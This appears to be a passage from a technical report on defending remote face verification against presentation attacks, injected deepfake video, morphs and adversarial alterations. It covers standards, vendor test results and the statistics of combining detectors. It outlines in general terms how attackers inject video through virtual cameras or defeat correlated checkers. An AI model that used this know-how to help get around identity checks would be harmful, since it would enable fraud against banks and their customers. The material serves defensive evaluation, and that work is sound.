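An active checker's unpredictable requests, such as to turn the head or read out a phrase, also help against injected recordings. Other challenges require nothing from the user. For instance, the phone's screen can flash colours in a random order while the system checks that the light on the user's face changes in the same order. In a version Schuckers described, the screen shows a random series of shapes, and the camera records their reflections in the user's eye along with the face. The system can also make the camera change focus and check that the picture blurs and sharpens at the right moments.

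If there are k equally likely sequences, a video prepared for one of them has a 1/k chance of fitting. With only two possible orders, such as left then right or right then left, the chance is 50%. A series of four flashes, each in one of four colours, has 4⁴ = 256 possible orders, so the chance is about 0.4%. Repeated attempts increase it. The FIDO Alliance limits certified face verification systems to five attempts. Over five attempts, the chance that the video fits at least once is

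1 − (1 − 1/k)⁵,

or 97% for two sequences, 4.9% for 100 and 1.9% for 256. The drafters of the international standard give more than a hundred possible orders as an example of enough variety.

The server has to choose the sequence and check the response. If the phone did either, an attacker who controlled the phone could choose a convenient sequence or report a false success. The server also has to encrypt the sequence so that the attacker cannot read it in advance.

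These challenges work best against recordings, including the genuine recording of Anna that a deepfake detector would pass. They are weaker against live face swaps, because the attacker can turn their own head and the software copies the movement. Reflected light is harder to imitate, since the software also has to produce the right reflection at the right moment. Schuckers said this "really raises the bar", but the published account of her talk gives no error rates. The FIDO Alliance expects challenges to help mainly against less sophisticated attackers.

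### Checking the device and the camera

The simplest source checks look for known signs of tampering, such as a virtual camera, changes to the phone's operating system, or an emulator (a program that imitates a phone on a computer). An app can also compare the video with readings from the phone's motion sensor. If the picture shakes while the sensor registers no movement, the video probably did not come from the phone's camera.

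Other evidence comes from the rest of the session, such as a location that does not fit the identity document. Haider, in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, cites a 2024 alert from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, which lists the use of a third-party webcam plugin during live verification as a warning sign. FinCEN notes that a single warning sign does not prove wrongdoing. An honest applicant may have installed such a plugin to blur the background in video calls.

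Attestation is a stronger method. A device, which could be a camera, uses a secret key to sign a statement about itself or its data.

1. The server sends the device a new random number.
2. A chip in the camera signs the picture together with that number, using a secret key that the manufacturer stored there.
3. The server checks the signature with a matching public key.

If someone altered the picture after the camera signed it, or submitted an old one, the signature check would fail, no matter how realistic the picture looked.

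Few operators can rely on such cameras yet. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts from the European Association for Biometrics consider attestation by the camera's built-in software technically possible but do not expect it to become mandatory soon. They also note that many webcams and built-in cameras remain unprotected. Phones more commonly attest that the operating system and the app are unmodified, which is useful evidence but does not directly show that a particular picture came from the lens.

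### Whether source checks will outlast image checks

The case for concentrating on the video's source is that evidence in the image is likely to disappear. Developers of image generators are trying to make their output look real, and each improvement removes traces that detectors depend on. These improvements don't make a digital signature easier to forge.

Victor Mendez, chief marketing officer of Verifyo, would stop using video as the main evidence where possible and have applicants present identity data signed by an issuer, such as a government, according to Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood*. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has also shown interest in moving beyond image analysis. Biometric Update's *US Homeland Security seeks tools to verify AI-generated digital twins* reports that, as part of a planned research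 programme on digital replicas of people, DHS wants verification tools that work inside operating systems, device drivers, browsers and hardware.

The main objection is that the attacker often owns the device that supplies the evidence. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* points out that encrypting the connection does not help, because the attacker can insert the false video before encryption. According to the international standard, an app cannot be sure its data came from a trusted camera. If the attacker has modified the phone's operating system, the reports about the camera may also be false.

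Browsers give even less evidence. Haider, who works for a company that sells identity checks, writes that an app can usually check more about a device than a web page can. The drafters similarly write that an app may have access to unprocessed images and the motion sensor, and can control the camera more closely. Injection is also easier on a computer than on a phone. A bank may therefore gain little from a well-protected app if it lets applicants switch to a browser, since attackers can switch too. Injection is a risk even on phones. In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, Allgrove says that most attacks target Android devices but that Apple products are also vulnerable.

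The signature on identity data shows that the issuer vouched for it, but not that the person presenting it is the rightful holder. If the bank uses a face match to check this, it again has to establish that the face is live and genuine.

The argument is convincing for attestation by protected hardware, but much less so for software that recognises known virtual cameras and emulators. That software also depends on traces, which attackers can remove by changing their tools. Even perfect attestation would pass a deepfake shown on a screen, because the camera would be signing a genuine picture of the screen. If source checks improve, some attackers will presumably return to screens and masks. The drafters recommend combining defences against the injection method with defences against the injected content, so that an attacker has to defeat both.

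### What the standards and certificates cover

Each of the three standards and programmes in the table omits laboratory tests of either presentation attacks or injection attacks. ETSI EN 119 461, a broader European standard for identity checks, covers both and requires tests of injection attack detection, according to Biometric Update.

| Standard or programme | Attacks shown to the camera | Injected images and video |
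|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Covers testing | Not covered |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Not covered | Covers testing |
| FIDO face verification | Laboratory test with limits on successful attacks | Laboratory checks the vendor's documents |

ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines the error rates used in earlier sections, including APCER and BPCER. It covers only attacks presented to the camera, so a product can do well under it without being tested on injected video.

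CEN/TS 18099 is the European specification *Biometric data injection attack detection*. The European standards body CEN approved it in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years. Experts from the European Association for Biometrics call it the only formal specification for injection resistance now in operation. ISO/IEC 25456, an international standard in preparation, builds on it. Andrew Hughes of FaceTec, who sits on the committee preparing the standard, expected the work to take about three years from early 2025, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*.

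The first working draft of the international standard, from April 2025, describes such an evaluation with three levels, though later drafts may differ.

| Level | Kinds of injected content | Methods of injection | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Developer's own assessment, or 2 to 3 days at an evaluation centre |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
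| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

At the two upper levels, the evaluators look for attacks that work rather than estimating a success rate. They record a vulnerability if they can repeat a successful attack. They score the attack's difficulty based on the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge it needed. An attack that scores above the level under evaluation does not count against the product. The evaluators also test the product with genuine users, and it can fail if it rejects too many of them, for instance more than 15%.

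The draft states that protection against injection methods usually depends on cryptography, but it excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that store keys. The European specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, has the same exclusion. A buyer whose vendor relies on attestation therefore needs a separate security evaluation of the signing system.

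FIDO's face verification programme tests the whole system, including the matcher. The laboratory tries 14 types of presentation attack with 15 people. The system may accept at most 7% of attacks of any one type and fewer than 4% of all attacks. For injection attacks, the vendor describes its protections in writing, and the laboratory checks that the description meets the requirement. The FIDO Alliance says that future versions may include the laboratory trying to break in. Version 5.0 adds test subjects at the programme's upper level and tightens the limits on matching errors, but Haider writes that the published requirements still do not require laboratories to carry out injection attacks.

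### The DHS test of deepfake detectors

DHS announced on 21 September 2026 that it would extend its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which had already tested presentation attack detectors. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the tests will now explicitly include deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. The deepfake test is the first in an experimental series called RIVR-X. Applications should open in December, and testing will continue into 2027, so there are no results yet.

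According to Singal, DHS will ask each company that enters a detector to contribute 1,000 deepfake images that its own detector catches but other detectors may find difficult. DHS wants to learn which generation methods are hardest to detect, and whether a detector that works on one method also works on others. The contributed images should make a more informative test than fakes from a single program.

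The way companies choose the images could still distort the results. A detector will do well on the images its own maker contributed, so DHS would need to exclude them from that detector's score or report them separately. If companies supplied all the images, the collection would also contain no deepfakes that every entrant misses, since at least one detector catches each image. DHS is also asking other organisations for deepfakes, which could help fill that gap.

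As Singal describes it, the test uses collections of images, so it measures the detection of synthetic content. It would not measure whether a product can recognise a substituted camera feed or how well it uses random challenges. A vendor's product could rank first and still accept the genuine recording of Anna. In 2024, DHS called for research proposals on technology to protect live video against injection, but that call did not compare products.

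### Tests in which no attack succeeded

Several vendors announced in 2026 that their products had stopped every attack in a test. *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reports this result for injection attacks on a product from Idemia Public Security. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* describes a 16-day test in which the security firm Citadelo failed to get an injected video past Innovatrics' software. Aware (2026) claims zero successful presentation attacks, but only for particular classes of attack.

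As with the silicone masks in NIST's test, a result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
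| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 failed attempts, a success rate of 1% remains plausible. If a bank faced 10,000 similar attacks a year, about 100 could succeed.

The bound applies only to the mixture of attacks in the test. If the 300 attempts included 30 of each of ten types, the bound for any one type would be 9.5%, and there would be no bound for an eleventh type. The choice of attacks can matter more than their number. In the first DHS rally, Identy.io's product stopped every attack, but the median product detected only 53% of attempts made with the instrument that was most effective against the products tested.

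The attempts also have to be independent, which is doubtful for injection. A printed photo may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next because the light has changed. A source check is more likely to recognise a particular virtual camera either every time or never, so running the same tool 300 times may be little more informative than running it once. The European experts also warn that an attacker who finds a tool that works can use it on a large scale. A success rate averaged over many tools would understate that risk.

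Searching for vulnerabilities is therefore a better way to test for injection than counting attempts. Citadelo's staff did such a search without access to the source code or internal documents, but they could analyse the app, try to alter it while it ran and replace the camera feed. The published account does not give the number of attempts, so the 3/n bound cannot be calculated, and it would have meant little for attackers who change their approach after each failure. The result is evidence that capable outsiders could not find a way in within 16 days. The draft international standard sets 25 person-days for its middle level, including preparing the attacks and writing the report. Several people may have worked on Citadelo's test, so the two figures do not show which test involved more effort.

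Such a result also applies only to the product version and platforms tested. Haider advises buyers to ask which attacks the laboratory tried, on which platforms and when. For example, a test of an Android app before its latest update would give a bank little evidence about the browser version its applicants use today.

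## Whether the models fail on the same images

The international standard on injection attacks recommends combining defences, so that an attacker has to defeat more than one. How much this helps depends on how many attacks both models miss. If each model misses 5% of attacks, together they could miss anywhere from almost none to the full 5%.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose an operator rejects an image if either of two checkers flags it, so that an attack gets through only when both miss it. Let A be 1 when the first checker misses an attack and 0 when it catches it, and let B record the same for the second checker. The averages of A and B are the miss rates a and b, and their variances are a(1 − a) and b(1 − b). The product AB is 1 only when both checkers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate P. The correlation between the misses is

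r = (P − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)),

which rearranges to

P = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

The table shows the result when both checkers miss 5% of attacks.

| Correlation r | Attacks that both miss | Share of one checker's misses that the other also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of successful attacks. At 0.5, the second checker catches only about half of what the first one misses. When the miss rates differ, the weaker checker may miss every attack that the stronger one misses, even at a moderate correlation. If one checker misses 5% of attacks and the other 20%, this happens at a correlation of about 0.46, the highest possible for those rates.

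The formula also applies to a matcher and a checker if accepting an attack counts as a miss for the matcher. When the attacks are good photographs, correlation makes little difference because the matcher accepts nearly all of them. Correlation does the most harm when both models miss few attacks.

Two models with nothing else in common can have correlated misses simply because the same type of attack is hard for both. Suppose a test has 900 prints and 100 masks. Each of two checkers catches every print and misses half of the masks, independently of the other. Each checker then misses 50 of the 1,000 attacks, or 5%. Both miss the same 25, ten times the 2.5 expected if their misses were independent across the whole test, and r is about 0.47.

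### Why models make the same mistakes

Shared training data also causes models to fail on the same images. Two checkers trained on the same public recordings have learned from the same tablets and printed photographs, and both lack examples of anything the recordings leave out. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues cite a study in which morph detectors tuned to one morphing technique did poorly on the others. If an operator combines two detectors trained on the same morphing programs, morphs made with a new program may get past both.

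*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) measures correlations between models' errors in tasks unrelated to faces. In one experiment, the researchers trained several kinds of model on the same photographs of objects such as cars and aeroplanes. The errors of two convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, were strongly correlated, but only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model. This suggests that using a different design can reduce shared errors even when the training data are the same. But each model had only 2,000 training images, and the researchers did not try to make the models accurate, so the effect may be larger or smaller for commercial checkers.

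Shared preprocessing can make both models miss the same fake. If one face detector crops the image for both, they both lose any edge of a printed photo that falls outside the crop. In NIST's test, error rates rose for every algorithm when zooming in put the photograph's edges out of view. If the app compresses the video, both models also lose the fine texture that would distinguish skin from print.

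The models may also share a base network. Developers often start from a large network that already recognises general visual features and adapt it to their task. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues adapted one such network, CLIP, to detect prints and screens, and Ramachandra's morph detector is also based on it. *XSA-MAD* (2026) describes another morph detector built on CLIP, and several of the strongest deepfake detectors in the comparison by Fischinger and colleagues use CLIP or similar networks. An operator could therefore buy detectors from three suppliers that all use the same base network. If that network discards some kind of detail, adapting it may not restore the detail.

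It is uncertain how much a shared base makes models fail on the same images. Li and colleagues conclude that it makes models' results more correlated. But to study shared bases, they compared the average performance of adapted models across tasks, which does not show whether two checkers miss the same image.

Studies of language models offer some further evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, more often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models also shared more errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. These studies used questions with several possible wrong answers, but a checker has only two verdicts, so two checkers that are both wrong always agree. An operator needs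 to know how often that happens.

Buying models from different companies does not guarantee that they fail independently. In the first of these language model studies, two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Mitek is the company behind ID R&D's face checker, so an operator who bought a checker under each name might be installing closely related models.

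### A morph detector built on a face matcher

Fischinger and colleagues also built a morph detector from ArcFace, a face recognition network trained to place different people's faces at widely separated angles. They kept the features it had learned for recognition and trained it further to distinguish morphs from genuine portraits. This is sensible because a network that separates identities well may detect when a portrait contains two of them.

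The ArcFace detector had the lowest average equal error rate of the seven they compared, 3.58% over six morphing methods, with rates from 1.99% to 4.66% on individual methods. The next best averaged 5.92%. SelfMAD++, which averaged 1.03% in the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, averaged 22.89% in this one. But on morphs made with OpenCV, its error rate was 0.85%, against 4.24% for the ArcFace detector. The two might therefore complement each other, but their separate error rates cannot show whether they fail on the same images.

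The ArcFace detector might miss the morphs that an ArcFace matcher accepts most readily. In the re-morphing method of Jin and colleagues, the detection score tends to fall as the matcher's similarity score rises, so the best-matching morphs are the hardest to flag. The ArcFace detector examines a single portrait and does not compare it with a live photo, so we cannot infer from this that it has the same weakness.

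To show that the detector and matcher share a weakness, researchers would need to run the same morphs through the detector and several matchers, with thresholds fixed beforehand, and record every decision. For each matcher, they would count the morphs that the matcher accepted for both contributors and the detector missed. A high count with an ArcFace matcher would not be enough, because a very good morph may get past every model. The researchers would also need matchers with a different base, and a second detector that has a similar miss rate but does not use ArcFace. If the ArcFace detector and ArcFace matcher had more joint misses than the other pairings, the shared base would be the likely cause.

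Fischinger and colleagues report only each detector's own error rates, so it is still unknown whether the models fail on the same images. Testing this would also take many images, because a detector that misses 3.6% of morphs misses only about 36 in 1,000, too few to compare several matchers reliably.

### NIST's test of four combined checkers

Ngan and colleagues combined checkers in the simplest way, by adding the attack scores that four algorithms gave the same image. For impersonation, they used the entries from Cyberlink, ID R&D, Kakao Brain and STCON whose separate results appeared earlier. For evasion, they kept Cyberlink and Kakao Brain and replaced the other two with algorithms from Aware and Onfido. The table compares the share of attacks missed by the combination with the share missed by the best single algorithm, both at a BPCER of 1%.

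| Attack type | Impersonation: best single | Impersonation: four combined | Evasion: best single | Evasion: four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Print or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| Silicone mask | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Protective face mask | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 0.4% | 13% | 6.2% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | not tested | not tested | 12% | 1% |
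| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 10% | 62% | 26% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | not tested | not tested | 0% | 4% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | not tested | not tested | 5.2% | 0.3% |

The best single algorithm changes from row to row, but the combination did at least as well as the best one on every type of impersonation attack. The fall from 7% to 0.4% on type 1 would be unlikely if the four algorithms made the same errors. The combination gained much less on type 4, as one would expect if the same images were hard for all four. NIST did not publish how many attacks each pair of algorithms missed together, so r cannot be calculated.

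Combining the scores made two results worse. In the evasion task, the Onfido and Kakao Brain algorithms on their own missed 7% and 12% of zoomed photographs. The Aware and Cyberlink algorithms were not among the ten best, so each must have missed at least 83%. Adding the scores gave these weak algorithms as much influence as the strong ones, and their low attack scores presumably pulled many photographs below the threshold. Flagging an image whenever any one algorithm gave it a very high attack score might have avoided this, but it would also have included each algorithm's false alarms.

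The measured gains are probably somewhat too high because NIST chose four algorithms that had done well on the same attacks used to test the combination. Testers could avoid this by choosing the algorithms on half of the attacks and measuring the combination on the other half. An operator choosing checkers today would also need them to work on future attacks, which other algorithms may detect better.

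Using several algorithms also takes more time. On NIST's test computers, the four impersonation algorithms took about 2.0, 2.2, 3.3 and 3.7 seconds per image. Running them one after another would take 11.2 seconds, which is too long for a border gate. Running them in parallel would take about 3.7 seconds but require more hardware.

Other evidence for combining checkers has a similar gap. According to *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions*, the leading teams in a 2020 contest all combined several models, but the published results do not show how much each model contributed, so some may have added computing time without improving accuracy.

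### One unified detector or several specialists

A developer can train one network to detect every kind of attack instead of combining separate checkers. In *Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2021) compared the two approaches on about 342,000 genuine images and 448,000 attacks. The attacks included 25 types in three categories: adversarial alterations, digital manipulations such as face swaps, and physical attacks such as masks.

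Their detector, UniFAD, groups the attack types by how similar they look to a network, ignoring the three categories.

1. The researchers train an ordinary network on all 25 types and calculate its average feature vector for each type.
2. A clustering method sorts the types into four groups with similar vectors. One group contains faces made by the generator StyleGAN along with two kinds of adversarial alteration.
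3. They train a new network whose early layers serve all attacks. It then divides into four branches, and each learns to distinguish genuine images from one group of attacks.
4. A final layer combines the four branch scores into one.

The table shows the share of attacks detected when each system wrongly flags 0.2% of genuine images, which is a BPCER of 0.2%.

| System | Attacks detected | Time per image |
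|---|---|---|
| Specialist in adversarial alterations | 29.64% | 1.4 ms |
| Specialist in digital manipulations | 34.55% | 11.6 ms |
| Specialist in physical attacks | 22.71% | 2.2 ms |
| Three specialists, scores added | 69.21% | 16.1 ms |
| Three specialists, highest score | 73.89% | 16.1 ms |
| Three specialists in sequence (cascade) | 77.46% | 5.2 ms |
| Three specialists, learned combination | 85.97% | 17.9 ms |
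| UniFAD | 94.73% | 2.6 ms |

Each specialist did well in its own category and badly in the others. The one for adversarial alterations, for example, detected 99.91% of those but only 0.58% of physical attacks. Such specialists detect different kinds of attack, so if the one for masks misses a mask, the other two will almost certainly miss it too.

The comparison strongly favours UniFAD, though some of the figures for simple combinations are doubtful. With three detectors, the sum of the scores is always three times their average, so the two rules should rank images identically and detect the same attacks. Yet the study reports that the sum detected 69.21% of attacks and the average 38.23%. The researchers must have scaled the scores or set the thresholds differently for the two rules, and better scaling might have improved the other combinations. The learned combination is a stronger baseline,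 but it still missed 14.03% of attacks, while UniFAD missed 5.27%.

UniFAD is also only partly an alternative to specialists, because its branches are specialists trained together. A single network without branches detected only 63.89% of the attacks, and four branches with randomly assigned attack types detected about 54%. UniFAD's improvement therefore came largely from the choice of which attacks to group in each branch.

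The branches can all miss the same attack. In all eight missed attacks that the researchers published as examples, every branch gave a score below 0.5, where 1 indicates an attack. The training and test sets also contained the same 25 attack types, so the 94.73% does not measure how well UniFAD would detect a new type.

Deb and colleagues assembled their data from existing collections. The people and cameras in these can differ between attack types, so a network can learn to recognise the collection instead of the attack. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) explains that a newer dataset, UniAttackData, reduces this problem by including every attack type for each person.

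Unified detectors have done well since then, but mostly in comparisons with other kinds of systems. *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) reports an ACER of 2.10% for a single small network, among the best entries in a 2025 contest. *UniShield* (2026) compares its unified detector with general-purpose language models that accept images. Neither result shows whether a unified network beats a well-tuned combination of current specialists. Researchers also continue to build single networks that contain specialists. *MS-MFAD* (2026) describes one that adds several expert components to CLIP and learns how much weight to give each for a particular image.

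The network described earlier, which combines attack detection with face matching, is the most extreme case of sharing. *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* reports that it is about as accurate as separate models. On physical attack types absent from its training, its accuracy was lowest for make-up used to impersonate someone (72.45%) and highest for silicone masks (93.56%). These figures cover only detection, so an operator would still need to know how many of the missed attacks also passed the face match.

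A unified detector is therefore a reasonable choice for known attacks, and it is much faster than separate models. Separate models are easier to justify for unknown attacks, because a weakness in UniFAD's shared early layers could affect all four branches at once. Separate models have this advantage only if they do not share a base.

### Adversarial alterations

Models can miss the same image by accident because of how developers built them, but an attacker can also cause joint misses deliberately with an adversarial alteration. A face matcher's score depends on thousands of pixels, and changes too small for a person to see can shift the score substantially if they all push it in the same direction. An alteration computed for one model can also mislead another that the attacker has never examined, which Kilany and Mahfouz call transferability. This is a serious problem for a defence that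 uses several similar models.

A presentation attack checker may not help when a person wears specially printed glasses or has a pattern of light projected onto their face, because the person is live and in front of the camera. If the checker looks only for signs of a print, screen or mask, it has no basis for rejecting the image. Kilany and Mahfouz describe four main defences against the alteration itself.

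| Defence | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Developers train the matcher on altered images with the correct answers | Works mainly on alterations like those in training, and can reduce accuracy on ordinary images |
| Cleaning every image | Software compresses or smooths each image before matching | Can remove useful detail from genuine images |
| Detection | A separate model flags altered images | Can miss alterations unlike those in its training data |
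| Purification | Software cleans only the images that a detector has flagged | Does nothing for alterations that the detector misses |

Some detectors analyse the image itself, while others analyse the matcher's internal values as it processes the image, since an altered face may produce an unusual pattern there even if it looks normal. The second approach ties the detector to one matcher, so an operator who replaces the matcher probably has to retrain the detector.

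Detecting altered images is harder for faces than for objects. Researchers designed many of these detectors for networks that choose from a fixed list, such as ten kinds of object. A face recognition system has no fixed list because new people keep enrolling. Kilany and Mahfouz write that detectors for altered faces have worked only in restricted settings, where the same limited group of people appeared in training and testing.

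A separate detector has the advantage of leaving the matcher unchanged. FaceGuard, the detector for adversarial alterations in the UniFAD comparison, combines detection with purification, so genuine images that it does not flag reach the matcher unaltered. Its 99.91% detection rate was for six known kinds of alteration. Kilany and Mahfouz warn that such add-on defences depend on how well their developers have modelled the range of attacks.

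Cleaning can also interfere with other checks. Heavy JPEG compression may remove an alteration, but in Ramachandra's tests it also raised his morph detector's equal error rate from 4.0% to 12.8%. An operator who cleans images for the matcher should therefore run the other checks on the originals.

### When attackers choose the weakest case

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues found that combinations of weak defences did not withstand an attacker who took the combination into account. They tested small images of digits and objects, so their finding suggests a risk for face recognition but does not measure it. It also shows that success against ready-made attacks is weak evidence of security, because the people who made those attacks were not trying to defeat that particular defence.

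An average miss rate has the same weakness. If a share wᵢ of the attacks in a test is of type i, and the system misses a share mᵢ of that type, the average is

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ.

The overall miss rate depends on the share of each attack type in the test, which the tester chooses. An attacker who knows the miss rate for each type can use only the type with the highest one. In NIST's impersonation test, the four checkers combined missed about 94 of 9,352 attacks, or 1.0%. They missed 10% of type 4 attacks, which made up less than 7% of the test. An attacker who used only type 4 would therefore be missed ten times as often as the average.

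Not every attacker knows which type of attack works best, and the best type may be expensive, so most may use whatever is cheap. In that case, the average over the attacks an operator faces is a fair estimate of current losses but a poor forecast, because attackers who fail with cheap photographs may switch to something else, and those who succeed may repeat or sell the method.

The most direct way to reduce shared failures is to use sensors that measure different things. A depth sensor, for example, can detect a good printed photo but adds little against a mask, so the operator has to choose sensors that detect the attacks the camera misses. Kilany and Mahfouz also cite research showing that an attacker can target one sensor in a system that combines several. Requiring each sensor's check to pass separately should limit the damage, since a high score from the targeted sensor could not make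 up for a low score from another. This defence suits border gates and phones with built-in depth sensors, but it is seldom available to a bank whose customers use ordinary webcams.

Limiting attempts helps against attackers who learn by trial and error. Some methods of computing an alteration need many responses from the system, and a limit of five attempts would stop them. The limit helps less against an attacker who already has a suitable method. If each type 4 attack had an independent 10% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once 41% of the time. The operator also has to count attempts across accounts and devices, or the attacker can spread them out. A limit also doesn't prevent attackers from practicing on another copy of the same product, or on a similar model from which an alteration might transfer.

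If the system withholds its scores, an attacker who is refused learns only that the attempt failed, not whether a small change helped. Genuine users lose little, since few would know what to do with a score of 0.43. The attacker can still learn from acceptances and refusals, but this takes more attempts. Withholding scores therefore works best together with a strict limit on attempts, although neither measure corrects the underlying weakness.

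To look directly for images that fool all the models, testers must assume an informed attacker. They need to know which models the system uses, whether they share a base and how the system combines their results. They should attack the whole system, because an image that fools each model separately may not fool the combined system. Such tests are expensive, and a retrained model can have new weaknesses. Operators who cannot afford a full test after every update could at least rerun the attacks that worked before and count how many now get past all the models.

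## Genuine people rejected by the checker

Every check an operator adds rejects some genuine users. When a system requires a pass from both models, their rejection rates roughly add up, so a checker with a BPCER of 1% turns away about one more genuine user in a hundred. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many attacks the checker stops and whether the people it turns away get through on the next attempt. Most may be delayed by only a few seconds, but some may be rejected every time they try.

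### When attacks are rare

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 sessions, 100 of which are attacks, and its checker misses 5% of attacks (its APCER) and flags 1% of genuine sessions (its BPCER). The checker flags 95 attacks and 999 genuine sessions, so fewer than 9% of the sessions it flags are attacks.

In general, if a share π of all sessions are attacks,

share of flags that are attacks = π(1 − APCER) / [π(1 − APCER) + (1 − π) × BPCER].

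The table applies this formula to the same checker with different numbers of attacks.

| Attacks per 100,000 sessions | Attacks flagged | Genuine people flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

A checker that produces mostly false alarms at a border gate could still be right in nine out of ten of its alarms on a website under heavy attack.

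The checker can be useful even if only a small share of the sessions it flags are attacks. At the bank, one in 1,000 of all sessions was an attack, compared with about one in 12 of those the checker flagged and about one in 20,000 of those it passed.

Catching more attacks hardly changes the share of flags that are attacks. If the checker caught all 100, the share would still be only 9%, whereas cutting the BPCER to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. An operator who insists on catching nearly every attack has to accept a higher BPCER, which lowers the share. In NIST's 2023 test, catching 99% of one attack type required a BPCER of 20%. At that rate, the bank would flag 19,980 genuine customers along with 99 attacks, or about 200 flags for each attack.

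If each flag takes $5 of staff time, the original checker costs the bank about $58 for every attack it stops. With only 10 attacks per 100,000 sessions, the cost rises to about $530. A bank that loses thousands of dollars to each fraud would pay either amount, but a gym with a face reader at its turnstile probably would not. These figures leave out customers who give up after a rejection and assume that the matcher would have accepted every attack.

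The number of flags is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. The bank would see 1,094 flags with 100 attacks and a BPCER of 1%, or with no attacks and a BPCER of 1.09%. Few operators know their BPCER precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

### Second attempts

If each attack attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, allowing three attempts raises the chance that at least one passes to 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%, nearly triple the risk of a single attempt.

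A genuine user's chance of passing on a retry depends on why the checker rejected them. After a blink or a passing reflection, the next attempt will probably work, but someone with a poor camera or a face unlike those in the training data may fail every time. A BPCER measured on single attempts does not distinguish these cases.

The next table shows two invented cases for the bank. In the first, every genuine customer has a 1% chance of rejection at each attempt. In the second, 0.5% of genuine customers are rejected every time, and the others have a 0.5% chance of rejection at each attempt.

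| Attempts allowed | Attacks that pass, out of 100 | Genuine customers rejected, bad luck only | Genuine customers rejected, some with a lasting cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 999 | 997 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 502 |
| 3 | 14 | Fewer than 1 | 500 |

A second attempt is worth allowing if genuine customers are rejected by chance. It admits about 5 more attacks and 989 more customers, and 90% of the sessions that fail twice are attacks. If some customers have a lasting problem, a second attempt still admits 495 more customers, but only 15% of the sessions that fail twice are attacks. A third attempt is harder to justify because it admits 4 or 5 more attacks and at most 10 more genuine customers in either case. Buyers should therefore ask vendors what share of people failed every attempt, as well as what share of images the checker flagged.

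Repeated attacks are not fully independent either. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) tested a morph detector by collecting three answers for each pair of photos and flagging the pair if any answer indicated a morph. The share of missed morphs fell from 23.33% with one answer to 19.17% with three. If the errors had been independent, it would have fallen to 1.3%, so the detector mostly missed the same morphs each time. The test had only 120 morphs and reused the same images, whereas new attempts at a camera vary more. But if a model tends to repeat its errors on an unchanged image, rechecking a rejected user's old picture will seldom help, so a retry should start with a new picture.

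An operator can offset the added risk of repeated attempts with a stricter threshold. To hold the chance of a successful attack to 5% over three attempts, the APCER for each attempt has to fall to 1.7%. The stricter threshold rejects more genuine people on each attempt. People rejected by chance will still get in within three attempts, but those whose images always score near the threshold may now fail all three.

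### Skin tone, ethnicity and sex

An average BPCER of 1% could mean 1% for everyone, or 10% for a tenth of the customers and 0% for the rest. Ngan and colleagues looked for such differences by setting each algorithm's threshold to flag about 3% of genuine images of white men. They then applied the same threshold to images of white women and of Black and Asian men and women.

The differences between groups varied by algorithm, and no group consistently had the most false alarms. For some algorithms, no group was far above 3%. The chart for one algorithm runs to 12%, which implies that it flagged at least one group about four times as often as white men. The smallest group, Asian men, had 665 images, so a BPCER of 3% would be uncertain by about ±1.3 percentage points, or more if several images showed the same person. Because there is no common pattern, a buyer has to test each product to find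 out which customers it rejects too often.

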